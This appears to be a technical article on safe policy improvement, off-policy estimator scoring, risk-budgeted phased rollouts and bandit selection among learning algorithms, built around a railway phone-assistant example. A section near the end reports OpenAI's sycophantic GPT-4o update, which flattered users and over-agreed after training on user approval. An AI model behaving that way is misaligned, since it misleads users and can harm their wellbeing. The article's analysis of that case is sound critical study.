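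Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline, but never more often. If all four callers had hung up on the clerk, the variant would stop using the clerk, while the original method would continue at 4%. The variant has no safety guarantee, but it did better in most of their experiments. They warn that it may be less suitable for repeated batches, where it can be better to keep trying such actions.

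For the original method, they prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

minus the improvement predicted from the data. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions. Applied to their own grid world, with 25 situations, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, a largest return of 1 and a threshold of 20, this comes to about 128 at $\delta = 5\%$. No policy there can lose more than 1. Bringing the expression down to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records per pair. The guarantee is therefore useless at realistic thresholds, and the case for SPIBB rests on experiments.

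Those experiments are fairly convincing for small problems. Laroche and colleagues trained on 100,000 random datasets from a grid world where the baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Even large datasets had the gaps that make ordinary reinforcement learning unreliable, but the SPIBB variant's average score over its worst 1% of runs was still above the baseline. A competing method that subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions did as well on average, but it had catastrophic runs on small datasets and worked only if the penalty was set almost exactly right.

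On randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB was too cautious when the baseline was weak and the dataset small, and ordinary reinforcement learning did better. When the baseline was strong, only the SPIBB methods still performed well in the worst 1% of runs. The results suggest that this kind of caution most benefits a service that already works well.

SPIBB also has an advantage over high-confidence policy improvement in long episodes. The high-confidence tests rely on importance weighting, and Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data needed for it grow exponentially with episode length. SPIBB's bound worsens only linearly, provided the largest return stays the same. Unlike importance weighting, however, SPIBB relies on a model of the environment.

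### Spending a budget on uncertain changes

A sharp threshold treats 19 records and 21 records completely differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget $\epsilon$ for changes in each situation:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the baseline and $e(s,a)$ is the estimated error for an action, which shrinks with the square root of the number of times the action was recorded. A change to a rarely recorded action therefore uses more of the budget than an equal change to a well-recorded one.

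Ignoring a constant factor, the errors in the bicycle example are 0.125 for the next train, 0.177 for the later one and 0.5 for the clerk. With a budget of 0.1, the railway could shift 33 percentage points from the next train to the later one, or 16 points from the next train to the clerk. The second change is more worthwhile because the clerk has a higher estimated value, so the clerk's share of these calls rises from 4% to 20%. The railway thus tries a promising option more often while limiting the risk, and the next batch will contain about five times as many records of that option.

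Nadjahi and colleagues prove that if the new policy's average estimated advantage over the baseline is also non-negative in every situation, then with high probability its value is at most $\epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's. Their main experiment used a budget of 2, which makes this limit at least as large as the whole range of possible returns. A second theorem drops the condition on advantages but assumes that uncertainty hardly increases from one step to the next. That assumption can fail when a familiar action leads to unfamiliar situations.

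On random problems with a strong baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning had one of the best average results but was unsafe in the worst 1% of runs. A fast approximate version of the soft method beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1%. In a simulated helicopter task with 10,000 recorded transitions and 300 training runs, ordinary deep reinforcement learning averaged 0.22, and the worst tenth of its runs averaged −1, the penalty for exceeding the speed limit. Both SPIBB and the soft version beat the baseline on average and in the worst tenth of runs. The soft version did best and was less sensitive to its setting, which matters to a company that can't try dozens of settings on real users.

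### Changing only a few decisions

All of these methods need to know how likely the baseline was to take each action. If the railway's first logs come from human clerks, nobody knows those probabilities. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) shows that SPIBB does considerably worse in a grid world when it has to estimate the baseline from the data.

Their method, Decision Points RL, considers an action in a given situation only if the data contain at least $N$ records of it there and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average. If no action qualifies, the new policy follows the baseline. For bicycle callers, the baseline's average is 56%. With $N = 20$, the later train qualifies at 62.5%, and the new policy offers it every time. With $N = 50$, only the next train has enough records, but its 50% is below the baseline's average, so the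 new policy follows the baseline.

Sharma and colleagues estimate an action's value from how recorded episodes ended, so their method can choose actions whose consequences vary widely. Suppose the assistant asks some callers an open question and gets hundreds of different replies. Each reply is rare, so a method that penalises every rare situation will avoid the question. But if callers who heard it were rebooked much more often than other callers, the company has enough evidence that asking it works.

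Their bound on the possible loss is

$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C(N)}{\delta}},$$

where $C(N)$ counts only the pairs with at least $N$ records. It does not grow with the number of situations that the baseline hardly ever encounters. For the 25-situation grid world and a threshold of 20, it gives at most 12.3, compared with SPIBB's 128. Limiting the loss to 0.1 would take about 300,000 records per pair instead of 33 million, which is a large improvement but still out of reach for most services.

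In a 10-by-10 grid world, Sharma and colleagues used as their baseline a "careless expert" that acts optimally except in a few places, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. Their method did better than its competitors in the worst 5% of runs and about as well on average. It also learned good policies for five Atari games from 100,000 samples each. The difficulty of the Atari test is unclear because the main text describes an expert that takes the worst action half the time, while the appendix describes one that follows a partly trained policy half the time.

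The most practical test used hospital records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Sharma and colleagues trained on 500 patient histories, with 16 combinations of fluids and drugs as the possible actions. Their policy deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, and it was the only one whose estimated value exceeded that of the doctors' decisions. These values are off-policy estimates, and nobody treated patients using the policy. Still, a doctor could review its few changes one by one, which is hardly possible with a policy that differs from the doctors' decisions everywhere.

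### Judging an estimator by the policies it selects

Whichever methods produce the candidates, the company still has to choose among them, and its choice depends on the off-policy estimator it uses. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a score for estimators that treats the $k$ policies with the highest estimates as a portfolio. It borrows from the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's return above a safe alternative by its volatility:

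$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best value among the } k \text{ policies} - \text{baseline's value}}{\text{standard deviation of the } k \text{ values}}.$$

The standard deviation is the population version, which divides by $k$ rather than $k-1$. Suppose the baseline is worth 1.0. One estimator selects policies worth 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so the best gain is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.082 and the score is about 2.4. Another estimator selects policies worth 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Its best gain is larger, at 0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.455, so its score is only about 0.7.

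The score uses the policies' true values, so a company can't calculate it for candidates it has never run. It can calculate the score in a simulator, or for past candidates whose results it now knows, and then use the estimator that scored best. The numerator contains only the best member because Kiyohara and colleagues have in mind a company that tests $k$ policies on users and then keeps the winner.

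Older measures can fail to distinguish useful errors from harmful ones. In an example by Kiyohara and colleagues, one estimator undervalues some good policies and another overvalues some bad ones. Both have the same mean squared error, rank correlation with the true order, and regret (here, the gap between the best candidate and the one ranked first). But the second estimator exposes users to the bad policies, and its SharpeRatio@k is lower.

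Kiyohara and colleagues compared five types of estimator on seven simulated control tasks, with 10 random seeds each. In each trial, the estimators ranked 10 candidate policies using 10,000 recorded episodes. The best estimator by SharpeRatio@5 differed from the best by rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, from the best by mean squared error in 42, and from the best by regret in 59. Picking one of the five estimators at random would give a different one in about 56 trials, so regret was practically no guide to which estimator had the best SharpeRatio@5.

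The best estimator also depended on the number of policies selected. In one task, per-decision importance sampling, which reweights each reward by the actions leading up to it, scored best when selecting four policies, but a learned model of future rewards scored best when selecting seven. A third estimator did better on both mean squared error and regret, but it did very badly when selecting more than three policies.

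These disagreements show that the choice of measure matters, but not that SharpeRatio@k is the right one. Its main weakness is that an unusually good policy raises the spread as well as the gain. If the best policy in the first selection were worth 2.0 instead of 1.2, the gain would be five times as large and no policy would be worse, yet the score would fall from 2.4 to 2.2. The score also ignores scale. Policies worth 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 get the same score, 2.4, as policies worth 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0.

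The standard deviation also doesn't depend on where the baseline lies. Another example in the paper compares an estimator that consistently undervalues policies with purely random selection. The score is higher for the estimator when the baseline is weak, but higher for random selection when the baseline is strong, because random selection is more likely to include a policy better than the baseline. This seems backwards, since a company with a strong baseline has the most to lose from bad policies. The company would do better to look separately at the best member's gain and the average shortfall of members that are worse than the baseline.

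### Training policies to be different

A portfolio can only be as varied as the candidates it is picked from, so Najib and colleagues train ten policies together to behave differently from one another. They learn a simulation model from all the data so far and then run the policies in it. The training objective combines the predicted reward, a penalty for unsafe actions and a bonus for the distance between the policies' trajectories.

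The bonus depends on the distance between the two policies that are closest together. If it used the average distance instead, nine policies could behave almost identically and the portfolio could still get the bonus because of one outlier. One of the ten policies is exempt from the diversity term, so the company always has a policy trained only for reward and safety.

Najib and colleagues implement safety in several ways. One is to build fixed limits into the policy, such as a permitted range for a machine's speed. Another is to penalise actions that would have been unlikely in the recorded data. This penalty is less restrictive where the data contain varied actions, so each diverse batch allows the next set of policies a wider range of actions.

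They tested both on a simulator of industrial control, running all ten policies for 200 steps each per batch and adding the results to the data. The costs below are those of the exempt policy, with standard errors:

| | Initial data | Final cost without diversity | Final cost with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits, 4 batches | 216.5 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 182.7 ± 1.2 |
| Penalty for unlikely actions, 3 batches | 234.0 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 194.0 ± 1.4 |

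Most of the improvement came from repeated retraining, with or without diversity. With fixed limits, diversity lowered the final cost by a further 6.2, only slightly more than the combined standard error of about 5. With the penalty, the difference is well within the noise. The text reports three repetitions and the results caption reports six, both small numbers for such a comparison.

With fixed limits, diversity made the simulation model's cost predictions more accurate, which plausibly explains the lower cost. After the first batch, though, the cost was higher with diversity (204.3) than without it (203.5). Najib and colleagues don't report what the other nine policies cost while they were collecting data. A company that has to run all ten on its users could easily lose more from those nine than it gains from a 3% improvement in the policy it eventually keeps.

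## How large a share should an untried policy get?

An untried policy needs enough users to show whether it is any good, but few enough that the company can bear the loss if it isn't. The growth-optimal share calculated earlier requires known odds and leaves out the value of learning, so it determines neither the minimum nor the maximum number of users.

### How many users a test needs

Suppose the railway has 10,000 callers a month and scores each one by the number of people she accounts for in the next month. In the earlier example, where a caller brings two people or none, this score has a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. The railway wants to detect a difference of 0.1 between the candidate's average score and the baseline's. For example, the number of callers might grow by 5% a month under one policy and shrink by 5% under the other.

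If $m$ of the $N$ callers get the candidate, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/m + 1/(N-m)}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference of 0.1 to pass this threshold 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The company therefore needs

$$\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{N-m} = \frac{0.1^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2} \approx \frac{1}{785},$$

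which gives about 860 callers, or a share of 8.6%. If the company only wants to know whether the candidate is worse, a one-sided test needs about 660.

The number depends heavily on the size of the difference. With 10,000 callers, the company can't reliably detect a difference of 0.05 even if it gives half of them the candidate. The smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is 0.056.

The total number of users matters mainly for small services. A service with 100,000 users needs to assign about 790 of them, less than 1%, to the untried policy for the same test. With 3,000 users, even an equal split gives less than 80% power. At 80% power, the test still misses one in five candidates that are 0.1 better.

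### How many users the company can afford to risk

In a phased release, a company gives a new version of a product to a small group first and then to larger ones. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) calculates the largest group that may safely receive the new version at each stage, using the results so far. Apple's App Store, by contrast, offers a seven-day phased release on a fixed schedule.

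The loss from one user is the outcome she would have had under the baseline minus the outcome she had under the candidate. The operator sets a budget $B$, the largest total loss it is willing to accept over the whole release. Exceeding the budget is called ruin, and the operator also sets the highest acceptable probability of ruin, $\delta$:

$$P(\text{total loss} \ge B) \le \delta.$$

The company has to estimate the total loss by comparing the two groups, because each user gets only one of the two policies.

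For the railway, a budget of 100 means that the test may lose it 100 of next month's callers, or 1% of them. Suppose it accepts a 1% chance of losing more. It expects the same average score from both policies and measures scores relative to that average, so its best guess is 0 for each. Its uncertainty about each average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and individual scores have a variance of 1.

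If $m$ callers get the candidate, the expected loss is then zero and its variance is

$$m^2(0.1^2+0.1^2) + m(1+1) = 0.02m^2 + 2m.$$

As in the earlier split between the two kinds of risk, the first term comes from not knowing how good the policies are, and the second is luck that affects callers individually. Under a normal distribution, a loss has a 1% chance of being more than 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so the largest group satisfies

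$$0.02m^2 + 2m = \left(\frac{100}{2.326}\right)^2 \approx 1848,$$

and $m = 258$.

About 72% of the variance at this size comes from uncertainty about the policies, so removing all chance from individual callers' outcomes would raise the limit only to about 304 callers who can get the candidate. Knowing the baseline's average exactly would raise it to 341.

The test needs 860 callers, but the budget allows only 258. To test all 860 at once, the company would need a budget of about 299 or have to accept a 22% chance of losing more than 100 callers. A budget of 299 may well be reasonable because, under the same assumptions, always using the better of the two policies would gain an average of about 560 extra callers every month after the test.

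This is less of a problem for larger services. If an operator is always willing to lose 1% of its users, the number it can lose grows with the size of the service, while the number needed for the test hardly changes. With the figures above, a service needs about 28,000 users to run the test within that limit. A service with fewer users has to spread the test over several stages, accept more risk or settle for detecting only larger differences.

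### Spreading the risk over several stages

To run the test in stages, the company gives each stage $t$ its own ruin probability $\Delta_t$, chosen so that

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\Delta_t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Before each stage, the method picks the largest group for which the probability of exceeding the budget by the end of that stage is at most $\Delta_t$, given the results so far and assuming the budget has not already been exceeded. The probability that the company avoids ruin at every stage is then at least the product above. If the data show that the budget is certainly gone, nobody else gets the candidate. The method also caps the group at half of the users, since an equal split gives the most precise comparison.

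A first group of 258 callers uses the whole 1% risk limit. If the railway plans ten stages and divides the risk equally, each stage gets about 0.1% and the first group shrinks to 184 callers. A service with no planned end can give stage $t$ a share of the risk proportional to $1/t^2$. With an overall limit of 1%, the stages get 0.61%, 0.15%, 0.07% and so on, and the first group has 236 callers.

Li and colleagues present the product rule as less cautious than adding up the risks of the stages. The difference is negligible here, because the product rule allows a risk of 0.1005% per stage and adding would allow 0.1000%.

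The second group depends on the first month's results. With the ten-stage plan and another 10,000 callers, the limits are as follows.

| Candidate's average in month 1, relative to the baseline's | Callers who may get it in month 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 higher | 570 |
| The same | 281 |
| 0.1 lower | 141 |

These groups respond strongly to rather weak evidence. With 184 callers, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.074, so a candidate exactly as good as the baseline will often appear 0.1 better or worse.

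If the candidate's average equals the baseline's every month, the groups are 184, 281, 231, 149 and 86 callers, and the total passes 860 in the fifth month. The groups grow at first because the company learns that the candidate is not terrible. They then shrink because the company never finds out how the earlier callers would have fared under the baseline, and this growing uncertainty counts against the same budget.

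A five-month test is awkward for a service that retrains every month, because the company would have to keep the candidate unchanged for all 860 callers to try the same policy. Li and colleagues expect companies to modify a new version during its release and suggest holding back part of the budget for later stages. That limits the loss, but the results would still come from five slightly different policies and couldn't be pooled as a test of a single policy.

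The company should also run the significance test only once, at the end. If it tests after each of five equal stages and stops at the first significant result, a candidate that performs the same as the baseline will be wrongly judged better or worse about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

### How well the limits held in simulations

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages and 500 users per stage. They gave the algorithm almost no prior information, so it had to start with very small groups. A larger budget or a higher accepted probability of ruin led to a faster release.

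In one scenario, the new version started out much worse than the old one and improved by a fixed amount at each stage. With a small budget and a low accepted ruin probability, the release could fail to reach half of the users. Capping spending at 400 of the 500 budget units in the first five stages made the release faster overall, because enough budget remained to expand once the new version had become good. In the same scenario, a bandit algorithm, which shifts users towards whichever version looks better, overspent the budget. Depending on its tuning, it started too aggressively or expanded too slowly.

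To check the ruin probability, they ran 5,000 simulations for each of four kinds of outcome: normal, correlated, all-or-nothing and prone to extreme values. The budget was 500 and the accepted ruin probability was 5%. For every kind of outcome, the budget ran out in only about 1.2% of runs, well below the limit. However, the description of these tests is inconsistent. The text describes the new version as better than the old one by 1, but the formulas for two of the four cases make it worse by 1. The formulas are more plausible, because a version that much better would almost never exhaust the budget.

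The limit failed in a fifth case, where the new version got worse at each stage. The algorithm predicts the next stage from the earlier ones, so it kept underestimating the loss. This could easily happen to a service whose callers tolerate a few bad calls before they leave, because the company would enlarge the new version's group before the losses appeared.

Li and his co-authors also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where one of them worked. They had only averages and variances for each stage, so they simulated the individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen a schedule without setting a budget, and their schedule roughly matched one that the algorithm produced with a budget of 1,500 and a 1% ruin probability. The match is weak evidence, because a suitable choice of budget can bring the two schedules closer together. The new version also did at least as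 well as the old one at all six stages, so the release did not test the protection against losses.

### Waiting until a candidate is clearly better

A company could also give every candidate a share of zero until it is confident that one of them is better. This avoids harm from worse candidates, but it can forgo large gains from a better one. If the railway's candidate is 0.1 better per caller, 1,000 fewer callers get a good result for each month the railway waits. If the candidate is 0.1 worse, giving it to 184 callers means about 18 fewer get a good result.

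Waiting makes more sense if a single failure is very harmful, or if candidates improve so quickly that a test of today's version will soon be outdated. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) works out how long to wait. In their setting, a company trains a new candidate every period but deploys one only at times fixed in advance, and each deployed candidate replaces the old policy for everyone. Fixed schedules suit medical software, for example, because the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers describe planned changes to an AI device before making them.

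They call the schedule a meta-policy. The best meta-policy maximises the expected average value of the deployed policies while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a budget $\epsilon$. An update is harmful if the new policy is worse than the one it replaces.

If candidates never get worse on average as data accumulate, the company should always deploy the newest one when it updates. It then only has to choose the update times. Zhou and his co-authors represent each schedule as a path through the periods $1, \dots, T$ to an end point $T+1$. A step from $i$ to $j$ means running candidate $i$ from period $i$ until candidate $j$ replaces it. With $V_i$ for the value of candidate $i$, the step has a reward and a cost:

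$$R_{ij} = \frac{j-i}{T}\,E[V_i], \qquad S_{ij} = P(V_j < V_i).$$

The last step, to the end point, costs nothing because no update follows it. The rewards and costs simply add up along the path. An algorithm can therefore find the best schedule by working forwards from the first period and recording the best path to each period for each amount of budget:

$$F(j,b) = \max_{i<j}\big\{F(i,\,b-S_{ij}) + R_{ij}\big\}.$$

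Suppose the railway's first candidate rebooks 70% of callers. Each further month of data adds 0.1 percentage points on average, with random variation of 0.2 points. A candidate is then worse than one trained a month earlier with a probability of 31%. After two months the probability is 24%, and after three it is 19%. These are some of the possible schedules for four months:

| Months with an update | Average rebooking rate | Expected harmful updates |
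|---|---|---|
| None | 70.00% | 0 |
| 4 | 70.08% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 70.10% | 0.24 |
| 2 and 4 | 70.13% | 0.55 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 70.15% | 0.93 |

With a budget of 0.25, the company should update once, in month 3. This gives it two thirds of the gain from constant updating for about a quarter of the risk.

### How the waiting time depends on the budget

To find general rates, Zhou and colleagues assume that the value of the newest candidate rises by $\mu$ per period on average, with random variation $\sigma$, and that both may change slowly over time. After $h$ periods, the newest candidate has an expected lead of $\mu h$ over the deployed one, while the random part has grown only to $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The probability that it is worse shrinks roughly like $e^{-\mu^2h/(2\sigma^2)}$. About $T/h$ updates fit into $T$ periods, and their risks must add up to no more than $\epsilon$. To leading order,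 this gives an interval of

$$h \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\log\frac{T}{\epsilon}.$$

The number of updates is therefore of order $T/\log(T/\epsilon)$. The deployed policy is on average about half an interval out of date, so the average loss per period is of order $\log(T/\epsilon)/T$. Zhou and his co-authors call this loss regret, but they measure it against a company that updates in every period, not against the optimal policy.

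They conclude that extra safety adds little to the wait between updates, because the budget affects the interval only through its logarithm. How much it adds depends on the length of a batch. For the railway's figures over ten years, with a total budget of 0.5 harmful updates, a calculation with exact normal probabilities instead of the approximation gives an update about every 11 months. Cutting the budget to 0.05 lengthens the interval to about 22 months. Ten times the safety for twice the wait is a good trade, but few companies would want to leave an assistant unchanged for almost two years.

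The budget counts harmful updates without regard to how bad they are, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A policy that rebooks 0.01% fewer callers counts as much as one that rebooks 20% fewer.

### Results from a stroke trial

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to receive aspirin or not. Removing patients with unknown outcomes left 19,285 records. A policy decided whether to give aspirin based on 35 patient characteristics, and success meant the patient was alive and independent after six months.

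They set aside a fifth of the records for evaluation. They drew 500 random sequences of patients from the rest and trained 46 successive policies on each sequence. The first policy was trained on 4,000 patients and each later one on 250 more.

Deploying every new policy led to an expected 22.5 harmful updates out of 45, or half. Even the least risky update worth making had a 43% chance of being harmful. For this problem, a company with any reasonable budget should keep the first policy. We can learn little from this result about how well the scheduling works, but it shows that retraining on more data can be about as likely to do harm as good.

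The method did better on simulated data with fast and steady learning. At a budget of 0.01 harmful updates, it achieved 82% of the gain from constant updating, while updating at the best fixed interval achieved 53%.

In all four settings, the algorithm did at least as well as every competing rule at every budget. This result was almost guaranteed, because the algorithm searches all schedules for the one with the highest estimated value, the competing rules each allow only some of those schedules, and the comparison uses the same estimates as the search. Only the size of the advantage is informative, and the paper gives no margins of error for it.

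A stricter version of the method adds a safety margin to each estimated risk so that the budget holds with high probability. It requires many independent histories of the whole learning process, but a service normally has just one, and resampling it, as in the stroke experiment, does not produce independent histories. The margins are also large. With 46 policies, 500 histories and 95% confidence, the method still assigns a risk of 0.085 to an update that did no harm in any history.

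### Why waiting can stop the learning

For these schedules, Zhou and colleagues assume that the deployed policy does not affect the data used to train later candidates, but in the multi-batch setting it does. In the stroke trial, half of the patients received aspirin whichever policy was nominally deployed, and the simulations also assigned treatments by coin toss. The candidates kept learning because the data always contained both treatments.

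Each call gives the railway data only about the policy that handled it, so after 11 months with an assistant that always reads the travel date back, the company still knows nothing about what happens when that step is skipped. More data make its estimates more precise for actions the assistant already takes, but the expected improvement per month, $\mu$, may shrink towards zero. The formula then gives an even longer wait.

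Giving the candidate a small share of callers avoids this problem. Even 184 callers a month provide some data on the new choices, and the company can still use a schedule to decide when to move everyone to a new policy. The small share then serves the same purpose as random assignment did in the stroke trial.

### Harms the test does not measure

All these calculations assume that the company measures the right outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

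OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. Before releasing it, the company ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage patterns. The results suggested that users liked the new version, and most automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

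The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

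OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Because the training and the A/B test both relied partly on users' approval, any behavior the training had exaggerated was likely to do well in the test too.

A New York Times investigation gives a similar account. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, also reporting on the investigation, names daily and weekly return rates as key measures of success at OpenAI.

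Experiments suggest that users' approval is a poor guide here. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict with someone else.

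A company that scores a policy by how many users return would count a harmful update as a gain if it brought more users back. The phased-release method would then raise the update's share faster. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the return rate more precisely, not the harm. Li and colleagues let an operator define the loss as the worst effect across several measures, but this accounts for the harm only if one of those measures captures it.

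A test can miss rare harms even when the company looks for them. If none of 860 users suffers a certain harm, its true rate could still be as high as 0.35%, by the usual 95% limit. That would be 35 callers a month for the railway and more than 1.7 million people for a service with 500 million users. The Decoder reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are not specific to the April update. There are probably others that nobody has reported, but even a harm that affected one user in 100,000 would almost certainly not appear in a group of 860.

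OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release if testers judge that the model behaves badly, even when the A/B results look good. An expert's objection can therefore now set the upper limit on a new model's share to zero. The company also planned an early testing phase with volunteers for some releases. Volunteers are useful for finding problems, but they differ from other users, so their average experience is a poor estimate of everyone else's.

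Withdrawing a policy can also do harm if people have grown attached to it. Before OpenAI's planned retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. A budget that covers only the test leaves out this harm, which grows with the candidate's share and the time users have spent with it.

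## Can a portfolio outperform its best member?

Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue at the end of their paper that a portfolio can outperform its most efficient member if the operator adjusts the shares during deployment, and that this requires little bandwidth and little computation on the devices. A portfolio with fixed shares can't do this, because its expected return is an average of its members' returns.

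The evidence for the gain comes from *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection* (Laroche and Féraud, 2017), one of two cited earlier papers that Laroche co-wrote. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. Its portfolio contains learning algorithms instead of policies, and each algorithm supplies a new policy every time it is retrained.

### A fresh bandit for every epoch

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards and learns from the results. Standard versions assume that each option's average stays the same, which is false when the option is an algorithm that is still learning. Laroche and Féraud's method, Epochal Stochastic Bandit Algorithm Selection (ESBAS), solves this by freezing all policies during each period, called an epoch.

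1. **Train.** Every algorithm trains a policy on all the episodes so far, whichever algorithm collected them.
2. **Reset.** The bandit discards its old results, which concern policies that no longer exist.
3. **Select.** Before each episode, the bandit picks one of the frozen policies, which then controls the whole episode.
4. **Double.** The next epoch lasts twice as long.

This is the multi-batch setting with one change: the shares can shift from one episode to the next. The bandit is UCB1, which picks the policy $k$ with the highest index

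$$\hat x_k + \sqrt{\xi\,\frac{\ln n}{n_k}}.$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is the policy's average return in this epoch, $n_k$ is the number of episodes it has controlled, and $n$ is the total number of episodes in the epoch so far. The square root is a bonus for policies with few trials, and $\xi$ sets its size. Laroche and Féraud used $\xi = 1/4$ in their dialogue experiments.

Suppose the railway is 100 calls into an epoch. Policy A has rebooked 56 of 80 callers (70%) and policy B has rebooked 12 of 20 (60%). A's index is $0.70 + 0.12 = 0.82$ and B's is $0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84$, so B gets the next call despite its lower average. If that call fails, B's index falls to 0.81 and A takes over. A's bonus then shrinks with every call it handles, while B's slowly grows. If A keeps rebooking 70% of its callers, B gets another call about 20 calls later.

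### How the whole can beat every part

Within an epoch, ESBAS's expected return can't exceed that of using the best frozen policy for every call. But Laroche and Féraud compare ESBAS with a single algorithm running alone across all epochs. ESBAS can outperform each algorithm in its portfolio because different algorithms may supply the best policy in different epochs.

Suppose one of the railway's algorithms learns quickly but soon stops improving, while another needs more data:

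| | Epoch of 1,000 calls | Epoch of 2,000 calls | Total rebooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 70% | 74% | 2,180 |
| Slow learner | 60% | 80% | 2,200 |
| Better policy in each epoch | 70% | 80% | 2,300 |

UCB1 would lose roughly 22 rebookings while finding out which policy is better, so the portfolio would still beat both algorithms.

Luck in training can also let a portfolio outperform its best member. Suppose each of two algorithms is equally likely to produce a policy that rebooks 80% of callers or one that rebooks 60%, independently of the other. Either algorithm alone averages 70%. A company that can pick the better of the two policies averages 75%, because there is only a one-in-four chance that both policies rebook 60%.

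Finally, the algorithms learn from each other's episodes. If one algorithm's policy always reads back the travel date and another's sometimes doesn't, both can learn from the calls without a read-back. Laroche and Féraud argue that varied policies produce less redundant data, so each algorithm may train a better policy in the portfolio than it would alone.

A company could get some of these gains by changing the shares only between batches. Adjusting them during the batch lets it find the better policy with smaller losses.

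### Small gains over the best member

Laroche and Féraud tested ESBAS on a negotiation game in which a dialogue system and a simulated user try to agree on one of four options. They built the simulator from human data, and the system misheard 30% of the user's sentences. The learning algorithms all used the same training method but looked at different features of the dialogue. Each run covered about 41,000 dialogues, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. These are some of the differences in total return:

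| Portfolio | ESBAS minus best member alone | ESBAS minus worst member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two learners, with 4 and 10 features | +90 | +121 |
| Four different learners | +28 | +275 |
| Eight copies of one learner | +22 | +22 |
| One learner and a fixed policy worth 1.01 per dialogue | −169 | +5,361 |

Of the 32 portfolios tested, 19 beat their best member by more than the margin of error of about 6, 11 did worse by more than that margin, and two were within it. Laroche and Féraud attribute the losses to very weak members.

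The gains are real but tiny. An advantage of 90 over 41,000 dialogues is about 0.002 per dialogue, where a typical return is around 1.1. Protection against a bad choice matters far more. In the last row of the table, ESBAS's return per dialogue was 0.004 lower than the learner's but 0.13 higher than the fixed policy's. That should be an excellent trade-off for a company that doesn't know which algorithm will work.

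None of the eight copies was better suited to the task than another. Each received an extra feature of random noise, so the trained policies differed by chance. The gain therefore most likely comes from luck in training and can't come from switching between fast and slow learners. The two-learner portfolio also supports this explanation, because neither learner dominated the selections on average and the better one varied from run to run.

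Two further experiments used SSBAS, a variant in which the algorithms update after every step and the bandit uses only the most recent half of its selections. SSBAS has no theoretical guarantee.

- **Fruit collection.** A program had to collect fruit from the four corners of a 5-by-5 grid as quickly as possible, with very noisy rewards. The portfolio contained four copies of the same algorithm with learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. SSBAS first favoured the highest rate, which spreads new information fastest, and later the lower ones, which are less sensitive to noise. After a million episodes, it needed half a step less per episode than the best fixed rate and two steps less than the worst. An episode took about 21 steps, so the gain over the best rate was about 2%.
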